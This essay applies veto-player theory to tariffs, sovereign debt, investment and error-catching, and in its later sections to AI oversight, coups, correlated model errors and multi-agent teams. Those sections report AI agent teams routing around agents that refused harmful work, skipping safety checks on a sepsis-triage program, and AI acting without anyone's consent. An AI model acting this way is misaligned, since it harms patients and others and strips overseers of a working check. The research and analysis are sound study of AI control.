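In April 2025, Trump raised a new tariff on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 percent, then to 125 percent the next day. With earlier tariffs, the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. He relied on a 1977 law that allows a president to "regulate" imports during an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this law does not authorize tariffs.

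Chief Justice Roberts observed that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could have restrained the president. Justice Gorsuch warned that a power handed to a president in this way may be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". *Delegation Running Ratchet* explains that a bare majority can give a president power, but Congress probably needs a supermajority to take it back, because most presidents would veto the attempt.

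Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026), in *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, reply that Congress has often reclaimed power. In 2011 it limited Obama's ability to move prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay through a spending bill, which he signed to keep the government funded. Congress also recently repealed two old authorizations for war in Iraq as part of a defence bill that passed by 77 to 20 in the Senate and 312 to 112 in the House. Because members voted on the whole bill, the totals don't show how many of them cared about the repeal.

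Congress had less success when it challenged a president directly. In 2019 it voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress couldn't override him. In 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, but he had already planned to end it a month later. Congress seems to do best when it can attach its demand to something the president needs.

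Tsebelis's theory explains why the tariff ruling was hard to reverse, but not why the justices made it. The court interpreted an ordinary law, so Congress could have overruled it by explicitly giving the president the power. But the minority could have filibustered such a bill.

Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours. That law caps them at 15 percent and lets them last 150 days unless Congress extends them. A divided Congress would therefore let these tariffs expire, whereas it would have left those under the emergency law in place.

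### When the government falls instead

Tsebelis also expects deadlock to shorten governments' time in office. If a coalition can't respond to a recession, for example, its members may leave or parliament may replace it. The new government can have different veto players, so a change that was impossible may become possible. Presidents usually have fixed terms, so Tsebelis thinks similar pressure in a presidential system may endanger the constitution itself.

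Paul Warwick found that coalitions tend to end sooner when their partners are further apart on policy. This fits the prediction that governments are more likely to fall when they can't respond to events, but distant partners may also quarrel for unrelated reasons. A sharper test would be to check whether distance shortens coalitions mainly after a recession or another shock.

Warwick's results also raise a problem for Tsebelis's expectation that governments will be short-lived where parliament contains parties that refuse to cooperate. Tsebelis expects this because the other parties then need a larger share of the remaining votes. When Warwick considered the characteristics of governments and parliaments together, only those of governments mattered for how long governments lasted.

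The claim about presidential regimes has less support. Tsebelis cites no direct test of it, and the United States has kept its constitution for more than two centuries despite its many veto players. The political scientist José Antonio Cheibub argues instead that presidential democracies have broken down more often than parliamentary ones because many of them followed military dictatorships, whose armies remained a threat.

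### Which changes can move elsewhere

Vetoes stop a change when no other body has the legal power to make it. When another body has that power, it may make part of the change itself, often in a form that is easier to reverse. A president can't raise the federal minimum wage for every worker by executive order, but can set terms for companies that work for the government. In 2021 Biden ordered many federal contractors to pay at least $15 an hour. The order covered only a small share of American workers, and Trump revoked it in March 2025 without needing a vote in Congress.

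## What is gained by being unable to act alone

President Biden could raise contractors' minimum pay without Congress, but he couldn't promise that the raise would last. Someone who can change a rule alone can also change it back, and so can their successor. Needing other people's consent makes a promise easier to believe and gives those people a chance to catch a mistake, but the same vetoes also stop some useful changes.

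### Why kings paid more to borrow

Suppose a safe borrower pays 4 percent interest, and lenders think there is a 20 percent chance that the king will repay nothing. To do as well on average, they have to charge him 30 percent, because 0.8 × 1.30 = 1.04. He pays that higher rate even if he never defaults. If he needed the consent of the lenders' representatives to default, and the chance of default fell to 1 percent, they could charge him about 5 percent.

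A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay his debts. But *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) points out that this reason is weakest in a dangerous war, when kings most need money. Suppose a king owes £100,000, and being able to borrow again is worth £10,000 a year to him. He does better to repay if he expects to rule for another 20 years, but to keep the money if he expects to lose his throne within five.

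England's kings treated their lenders badly. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid that year's interest but not the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan year after year, mostly without interest. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid nothing until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payments on more than a million pounds of debt.

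The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and made Parliament much stronger. North and Weingast argue that the Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, raise taxes or make laws, and could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament also set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 the Bank of England, which private lenders owned, handled the government's loans, so a government that cheated its old lenders would have had trouble borrowing more.

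Parliament could have cheated lenders too. North and Weingast think the division of power discouraged this. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could grant the money, so anyone who wanted a favour at public expense needed both to agree.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, mainly to pay for a war with France. Interest rates on new long-term loans fell:

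| Year of loan | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1693 | 14% |
| 1697 | 6.3% |
| 1698 | 8% |
| 1707 | 6.25% |
| 1721 | 5% |
| 1731 | 3% |

A borrower who suddenly wants far more money would normally have to pay a higher interest rate. North and Weingast infer from the falling rates that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence than it looks. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution and moved with Dutch rates. Part of the fall may therefore have come from cheaper credit across Europe. They also found that Britain paid no less than European countries that protected property less well. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still defends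 1688 as a turning point, but credits a different set of constitutional reforms. The amount borrowed is stronger evidence, since earlier kings had also fought expensive wars but had never managed to borrow that much.

### Whose veto protected the lenders

Whether Parliament's consent could reassure lenders depended on what its members wanted. Most members of both houses owned land, and taxes on land helped to service the debt, so many of them stood to gain from a default. Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* that lenders were safe only when the Whig party had enough power to protect them. Most Whigs also owned land, but their party included London's financiers. By Stasavage's account, the landowning Whigs supported repayment and the land tax in return for the financiers' support on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne.

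In 1710 the queen appointed a Tory government, and the Tories then won a landslide in the House of Commons. Shares in the Bank of England fell by 20 percent between July and early November, and the interest rate on new government loans rose. In 1711, still under the constitution of 1688, the government made holders of its short-term navy debt exchange it for shares in the new South Sea Company.

Stasavage also compared interest rates with party control between 1690 and 1730. Each house that the Whigs controlled was associated with a rate about one percentage point lower, after he allowed for inflation, the amount borrowed and the downward trend in rates. The size of the effect is uncertain, because he had only 31 observations and the Whigs returned to power in 1714 and 1715, soon after a peace treaty. But the Bank's shares fell within months, during a war that had already lasted years, and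 that is hard to explain without the change of party.

In *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), Stasavage concludes that Britain's financial revolution was secure only from 1715, when the Whigs began their long dominance. By Tsebelis's rules, one party's control of both houses reduces the number of effective veto players. Lenders trusted the government most when it had fewer veto players, because those that remained sided with the lenders.

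An extra veto can even cause a default. Suppose tax revenue falls, and the government can pay its lenders only by raising taxes or cutting the army. If one house vetoes the taxes and the other vetoes the cuts, the lenders go unpaid, although nobody voted to default. Stasavage thinks the Bank of England reduced this danger. More and more of the government's money passed through the Bank, which could hold it back if the government stopped paying its lenders. Changing the Bank's privileges required the consent of both houses, so lenders needed a friendly majority in only one. Between 1701 and 1708 the Whigs controlled the House of Lords but not the Commons, and interest rates stayed fairly low.

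France could have added a veto in 1715, when the duke of Saint-Simon urged the regent to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met for a century. Saint-Simon expected it to choose default. Most of its members would come from the provinces and have to pay any new taxes, while most of the king's lenders were financiers and office-holders in Paris. The regent never summoned it and defaulted on his own authority. Stasavage's example shows that requiring an assembly's consent would not have reassured lenders if its members preferred not to pay them.

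English lenders could trust Parliament partly because it represented the rich. Customs and excise duties paid the interest on most of the loans in North and Weingast's list. Ordinary people paid those duties when they bought taxed goods, and few of them could vote. By making a believable promise to repay the lenders, Parliament also committed itself to keep taxing everyone else.

### Investors and the number of vetoes

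Someone who builds a factory faces a similar problem to someone who lends to a king. The government can offer low taxes to attract the investment, then raise them once the factory is built. In *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000), Witold Henisz measured how hard it is for governments to change policy in this way. His measure combines the number of independent branches that have a veto with how preferences differ between and within them. A legislature that the president's allies control is therefore a weaker check than a hostile one, as in Tsebelis's theory.

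Using three statistical methods, Henisz found that countries with stronger constraints grew faster. Two of the methods are designed to deal with the possibility that growth also leads to constraints. How well they work depends on finding something that affects a country's constraints but has no other effect on its growth, which is always difficult with whole countries.

Constraints on government may help investors more than they help other people. Alvarez-Barreno, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, distinguishes between horizontal constraints, which come from other branches of government, and vertical constraints, which come from voters. Horizontal constraints were associated with more private investment. Vertical constraints improved living conditions through education, health and public spending, and Alvarez-Barreno thinks these do more for development overall.

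In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre asks why investment fell more in some countries than in others during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. He argues that investors fear both a government that can change policy on a whim and one that can't change it when it must. Adding veto players reduces the first risk but increases the second. MacIntyre therefore describes a U-shaped relationship, in which the danger to investors is greatest where there are very few veto players or very many.

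Indonesia and Thailand were at opposite ends of the U-shaped curve. President Suharto had ruled Indonesia for three decades, and nobody could veto his decisions. In September 1997 he postponed expensive building projects to calm investors, but within two months he let 15 of them go ahead. He also closed 16 failing banks, including one that belonged to his son, but his son was soon running another. Thailand's six-party coalition put off dealing with failing finance companies, some of which were linked to coalition politicians. *Political Institutions and the Economic Crisis in Thailand and Indonesia* (1999) argues that political institutions shaped both responses, and that the responses badly damaged investors' confidence.

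In the Philippines, a president and two chambers had to agree on laws, which put it between Thailand and Indonesia in its number of veto players. Its economy shrank by less than 1 percent in 1998, while Thailand's shrank by more than 7 percent and Indonesia's by about 13. That fits the theory, but less foreign money had also entered the Philippines during the boom, so less could leave. Comparing only a handful of countries can't separate these explanations.

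Larger comparisons give conflicting results about vetoes and recovery. Gaviria, Panizza and colleagues found that countries with strong political constraints tended to recover quickly from economic shocks. Among countries forced to devalue their currencies, Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti found that recovery depended more reliably on how broad a group the leader had to answer to than on how many obstacles there were to changing policy. Suharto answered to very few people, so Indonesia's troubles fit their explanation as well as MacIntyre's.

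### Catching mistakes

A second benefit of needing consent is that another person may notice a mistake. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone's promises, and it applies even when everyone wants the same thing. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) calculates how often an organisation approves good and bad projects when its members judge them imperfectly.

Suppose each reviewer approves a good project with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If three reviewers judge independently and all must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent, and a bad one with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.

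| Approvals needed | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 90% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 66% |
| Two of three | 97% | 22% |
| All three | 73% | 2.7% |

Requiring a majority of three reviewers stops more bad projects and lets more good ones through than relying on a single reviewer. Giving each of the three a veto stops most of the remaining bad projects, but it also stops about a quarter of the good ones.

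Whether that is worth it depends on what the projects do. For five good proposals and five bad ones, the next table gives the average total benefit under different assumptions about each project's effect.

| Approvals needed | Good +10, bad −10 | Good +10, bad −30 | Good +50, bad −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 30 | 0 | 180 |
| Two of three | 38 | 16 | 211 |
| All three | 35 | 32 | 178 |

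Vetoes are the best rule here only when a bad project does much more harm than a good one does good. Requiring three approvals instead of two blocks another 24.3 percent of the good projects and 18.9 percent of the bad ones. The change is worthwhile if the total harm from the bad projects would be more than 1.29 times the total benefit from the good ones (0.243 ÷ 0.189). If there are equal numbers of each, a bad project has to do about 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. If only one project in ten is bad, it has to do more than 11 times as much.

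The case for a veto is clearest when a mistake can't be undone. A bad project that does 10 units of harm a year does 10 in total if someone cancels it after a year, and 200 if it has to run for twenty. But vetoes can also make a mistake hard to undo. Three reviewers who must all agree would reject a good proposal 27 percent of the time, even when the proposal is to cancel a bad project. It would make sense to require more people's consent to start something dangerous than to stop it.

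All of this depends on the reviewers judging independently. If their judgments are always identical, three reviewers approve 90 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, the same as one reviewer would. If they share the same judgment on half the projects and judge the rest independently, they approve about 16 percent of the bad ones. Veto players who belong to the same party or rely on the same advisers may be close to this case, and so may copies of one AI system that check each other's work.

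Reviewers may also take less care when they know that others will check. Sah and Stiglitz mostly treat each person's error rate as fixed. If each of the three reviewers relaxed enough to approve half of all bad projects, 12.5 percent would pass instead of 2.7 percent.

Reviews take time and effort too. If three reviewers take turns and stop at the first refusal, a bad project needs an average of 1.39 reviews (1 + 0.3 + 0.09) and a good one 2.71. If they all review at the same time, every project needs three reviews, but the decision is quicker. Similarly, when a legislature's chambers consider a bill one after the other, the second chamber doesn't have to consider bills the first rejects, but the process takes longer.

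Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation has the same goal, whereas Tsebelis's veto players want different things. A senator may reject a good reform because it would close a factory in her state. Real vetoes will therefore stop more good projects than the table shows, although they may also stop projects that only their proposers would call good.

A veto also screens only what somebody proposes. Three reviewers who can reject a badly designed flood wall have no power to make anyone propose a good one, and policy drift shows that doing nothing can be as harmful as a bad decision. The last column of the table roughly represents an emergency, in which a good measure is worth far more than usual. Three vetoes do slightly worse than a single reviewer in that column, because rejecting a good measure does so much more harm.

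### Good rulers and bad ones

The same arithmetic suggests that vetoes should narrow the gap between good and bad leaders. Suppose a gifted ruler approves every good project and only 10 percent of bad ones, while a poor ruler approves 60 percent of projects of either kind. Each rules alone at first, and then needs the consent of two ordinary reviewers like those above. With five good proposals worth 10 each and five bad ones that cost 10 each, the average results are:

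| | Gifted ruler | Poor ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 45 | 0 |
| Needs two others' consent | 40 | 22 |

The vetoes leave the country 5 worse off under the gifted ruler and 22 better off under the bad one. People who were sure of getting a gifted ruler would do better without vetoes.

Leaders also choose other officials, who then choose their own successors. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralized system. A very capable person at the top greatly improves appointments throughout the system, and an incapable one can do correspondingly more damage.

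Testing whether individual rulers matter is hard because countries often change leaders when the economy is already changing. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident after the Second World War, because the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. They compared growth in the years before and after each death to see whether it changed more than it normally does from one period to the next.

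Growth changed unusually much after the deaths of autocrats, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. China's growth, for example, rose markedly after Mao Zedong died in 1976. The data showed no such effect in democracies. The effect was strongest where the autocrat had ruled without political parties or a legislature, and this comparison comes closest to testing the effect of vetoes. These results are good evidence that a single person can change a country's fortunes more when fewer others can refuse. But democratic leaders differ from autocrats in other ways, such as having to win elections, so vetoes may be only part of the reason.

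Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira compared growth rates across countries and found a wider spread among autocracies. Both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing countries were more likely to be autocracies than democracies. Almeida and Ferreira didn't think their evidence favoured any particular explanation. Many autocracies depend on oil or a few other exports, so changes in world prices could produce some of the spread whoever was in charge.

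## What an AI that needed nobody's consent would lose

Some researchers fear that an AI far more capable than any human would pursue a goal people don't share and gain enough power to impose it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations. A large company also pursues goals that differ from most people's and can do things no individual could. If the reasoning held, such companies should be on course to take control of the future, yet people can mostly contain the problems that companies cause.

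Grace mentions some possible explanations. Companies are made up of humans, which may help rein them in, and they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace adds that anyone who relies on these explanations has to include them in the argument about AI.

Grace doesn't discuss veto players, but Tsebelis's theory is one way to spell out the point about humans. Directors, regulators and lenders can each refuse something a company needs, so the company can rarely pursue one goal as far as possible. If that is part of what restrains companies, their record is weak evidence of how an AI that needs nobody's consent would behave.

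*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that AI is better compared to the strongest human organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals, apparently come close to using them several times, and caused great disasters. Companies might have built such arsenals too if governments had let them. The reply concludes that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the fear about AI.

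That record doesn't show that vetoes are the main restraint either. Mao Zedong's policies led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and few could refuse him. But an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's consent, and none has done so since 1945. Fear of retaliation and the presidents' own wishes must explain much of that restraint.

### Deciding alone

Tsebelis developed his geometry for governments, but it gives a rough picture of what an AI would gain and lose by deciding alone. Suppose an AI sets a fishery's yearly catch, now 40 tonnes. A conservation board wants 45 tonnes and the fishing crews want 60. If both must consent, they will accept only an increase to less than 50 tonnes.

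| What the AI wants | If it decides alone | If it needs both consents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | just under 50 |
| 55 | 55 | just under 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |

An AI that decides alone will set an extreme catch only if it prefers one. An AI that prefers 55 would set a moderate catch even if nobody could veto it. Vetoes matter most when nobody knows which catch the AI prefers.

An AI's goal might also leave something out. Suppose its only goal is to catch more fish from a lake, and a chemical would raise the catch slightly but ruin a village's drinking water. The AI would use the chemical, because its goal doesn't include the water. If the villagers had a veto, they would block the chemical, and they wouldn't need to understand the AI's goal to do so. But nobody would protect the lake's birds unless some veto player cared about them.

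How much this matters depends partly on how closely an AI's goals match human ones. Grace thinks the differences may be small, since AI systems trained on photographs of faces rarely produce a face without a nose. Others expect an AI's goals to match human ones well in familiar situations and very badly in some unfamiliar ones. If they are right, a long record of good decisions would be weak evidence that nobody needs a veto.

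An AI that decides alone also loses the chance for someone else to catch its mistakes. A very capable AI might gain little from that check. Suppose it approves every good project and only 1 percent of bad ones. An ordinary reviewer, who approves 90 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, is then given a veto. The reviewer stops 10 percent of the good projects and another 0.7 percent of the bad ones. With equal numbers of each, the veto is worthwhile only if a bad project does more than 14 times as much harm as a good one does good. A veto would therefore not be worthwhile for most routine decisions, but it could still be for those that could kill many people.

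A lone AI would have trouble making believable promises, as did the kings who could default whenever they chose. Grace points out that people have a reason to avoid relying on AI systems whose values they can't check, even if those values are good. If someone else could stop the AI from breaking its word, people would have less need to know its values.

In return, the AI would gain speed and could correct policy drift. It could raise a minimum wage the same month prices rose, without waiting for a legislature. But it would set the wage at the level it preferred, as the agency does in Callander and Krehbiel's model, and that might not be the level the legislators originally chose.

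### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a dictator whom nobody can legally overrule needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's taxes, work and obedience. Soldiers can refuse orders, which limits how much harm a government can do to the population they come from. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore what they want.

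A large enough group of soldiers can act as a veto player, though a single soldier can't. If a ruler needs 700 of 1,000 soldiers to carry out an order, any 301 can stop it by refusing. If machines can do the work of 500 soldiers, the ruler needs only 200, and 801 would have to refuse. Once machines can do the work of 700, the soldiers couldn't stop the order even if all of them refused. The constitution could stay the same throughout, so a count of formal veto players wouldn't show the change.

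Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply similar reasoning to seizures of power. A coup has usually needed many people's cooperation, but AI could do those people's work for a small group. Davidson and his colleagues are especially concerned about AI systems loyal to one leader, and about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. One of their proposals is to share that access among several independent groups, which would give more people a chance to resist.

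Even without a coup, people might give up their power to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to competitors that let AI decide, and expect similar pressure on states. They also doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. A company that no longer needs workers can use its money to influence laws as well as markets. In Tsebelis's terms, the veto players would all move in the same direction, so having several would make little difference.

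*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar accounts, pointing out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks reasonable so far, since AI has advanced quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote. It is less certain that institutions will adapt too slowly. Legislators could, for example, require human consent for some uses of force even if machines were cheaper.

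Another approach is to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the company Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Anthropic calls the need for many people's cooperation a "natural check" on illegitimate seizures of power and warns that AI could remove this check. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures require, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

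Claude is supposed to refuse to help with the most flagrant attempts to seize power, without weighing that refusal against other benefits, however persuasive the argument. The rule covers only Claude's own actions, so it doesn't require Claude to stop other people's coups. This resembles Montesquieu's power of rejecting without the power of resolving. Anthropic accepts that such limits will sometimes have bad results. For instance, Claude shouldn't undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent a biological attack.

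An essay in Lawfare objects that a constitution normally limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do. The instruction to refuse Anthropic is a kind of limit, but Anthropic writes the document and trains the model, so it could remove the limit, much as a majority of senators can abolish the filibuster. The instruction therefore protects better against a customer or a single employee than against the whole company.

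Copies of an AI also refuse differently from a crowd of people. If each of the 1,000 soldiers independently has a 40 percent chance of refusing the order, about 600 will obey, too few to carry it out, so the order will almost certainly fail. If 1,000 copies of one AI all make the same judgement, with a 40 percent chance of refusing, the order succeeds 60 percent of the time. The copies are the better safeguard if the chance of refusal is only 20 percent in both cases. About 800 soldiers would then obey, which is enough, while the copies would still stop the order one time in five.

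### Whether several AIs would check one another

Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a second AI with the same ideal point as the first adds no constraint on policy change, even if each has a veto. AIs with different aims could restrain each other, but this might not help people. If their aims lie on the same side of the public's preferred policy, they can agree to move policy further from what the public wants. They could also trade favours in ways that harm anyone without a veto.

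Even AIs with the same aims could catch one another's mistakes if they made different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often mistakes overlap among more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a second model that gives the same wrong answer is still a poor check on the first.

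Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. A group of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* carries about as much information as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6.

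All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and about 9 percent of those answers were wrong. A rule requiring unanimous approval would not have caught those mistakes. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagree about such questions, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But human judges did better on the same measure of independence, scoring between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions.

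An obvious remedy is to have models from different families check each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how much this helps. If two reviewers each approve a share *p* of bad projects, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both approve is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to reviewers who each approve 30 percent of bad projects, using two correlations from the paper, and then to more accurate reviewers.

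| Two reviewers | Correlation | Bad projects both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9% |
| Different model families | 0.26 | 14% |
| Same model family | 0.36 | 17% |
| Same family, but each approves only 20% of bad projects | 0.36 | 10% |

In this example, making the reviewers more accurate helps more than taking them from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims, and pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9 percent. When the researchers read the judgements another way, mixing families made the result slightly worse.

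### Teams that check less than one agent

These studies measured separate judgements. AI agents that work together can also affect how carefully each one checks. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. The teams did more for the client's business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely.

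When some agents in the consulting tasks refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A refusal is a veto only if the work can't continue without the person who refuses, and these agents, like an extra party in an oversized coalition, weren't needed. Refusals explain only part of the ethics gap. About 78 percent of it remained after Shen and colleagues removed every case in which an agent or team had refused the task.

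Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

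With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's ability was therefore a poor predictor of how well a team of its copies would behave.

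Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the patients it missed or fix the problem. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker for the news task. The agents mostly kept to their own piece of the work and left the whole to others, as reviewers may do when they know others will check.

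Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer's approval for every piece of code, which gave the reviewers a veto. This didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The teams did better when one agent was named safety lead, with permission to alter any part of the program, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements. Together, these two changes raised the share of sepsis cases the teams caught by about 32 percentage points.

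The safety lead helped more than a reviewer did, perhaps because the lead could rewrite a bad program while a reviewer could only send it back, though the lead was also the only agent with clear responsibility for the whole result. Each team used a single Anthropic model, so the experiments don't show how a team of agents with different aims would behave.

### Several values inside one agent

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose a way for a single agent to take several moral theories into account. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the agent thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. In the version Newberry and Ord favour, an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning.

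That small chance gives a minority bargaining power. Suppose 90 delegates want a policy of 0 and ten want 100, and each delegate's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and what they want. The majority's expected loss from the random vote is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000, so it would prefer any certain policy below about 32. The minority's expected loss is 9,000, so it would prefer any certain policy above about 5. Both sides gain from settling on a policy between about 5 and 32. Under majority rule the policy would be 0, and if each theory had a veto, any existing policy between 0 and 100 would stay.

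An AI with an internal parliament might avoid pushing one value to its limit without making its policies as hard to change as those of a government with many veto players. But the delegates would all rely on the AI's beliefs about the world, so they would share its factual mistakes. The AI also couldn't reassure anyone who feared that it might change the parliament.

### When a human veto is worth little

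A veto over an AI works only if the AI can't act without the veto holder's consent. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, ethics committees that approve research on people, and export controls. Each applies at a point where someone can still stop the activity. For example, nuclear controls restrict the enrichment of uranium but leave people free to study its chemistry. The comparison also suggests that voluntary rules don't stop people who are determined to break them. A veto over an AI would likewise have to cover something the AI needs, such as a payment that only a bank can release.

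The person with the veto must also be able to judge what the AI proposes. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do work that is too fast, too large in scale and too complex for humans to oversee closely. If an official receives 1,000 proposals a day and can study 20, she has to decide on the other 980 without understanding them. Her veto does nothing if she approves them all, and she loses the good ones too if she refuses them all, as in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. She could ask another AI for advice, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

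She must also be able to tolerate what happens if she refuses. Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply, and rejecting its plan means the taps run dry. She would then accept almost any plan, for the same reason voters accept a large school budget if the schools will otherwise close. Her veto would be worth much more if the city kept enough trained staff to run the pumps without the AI.
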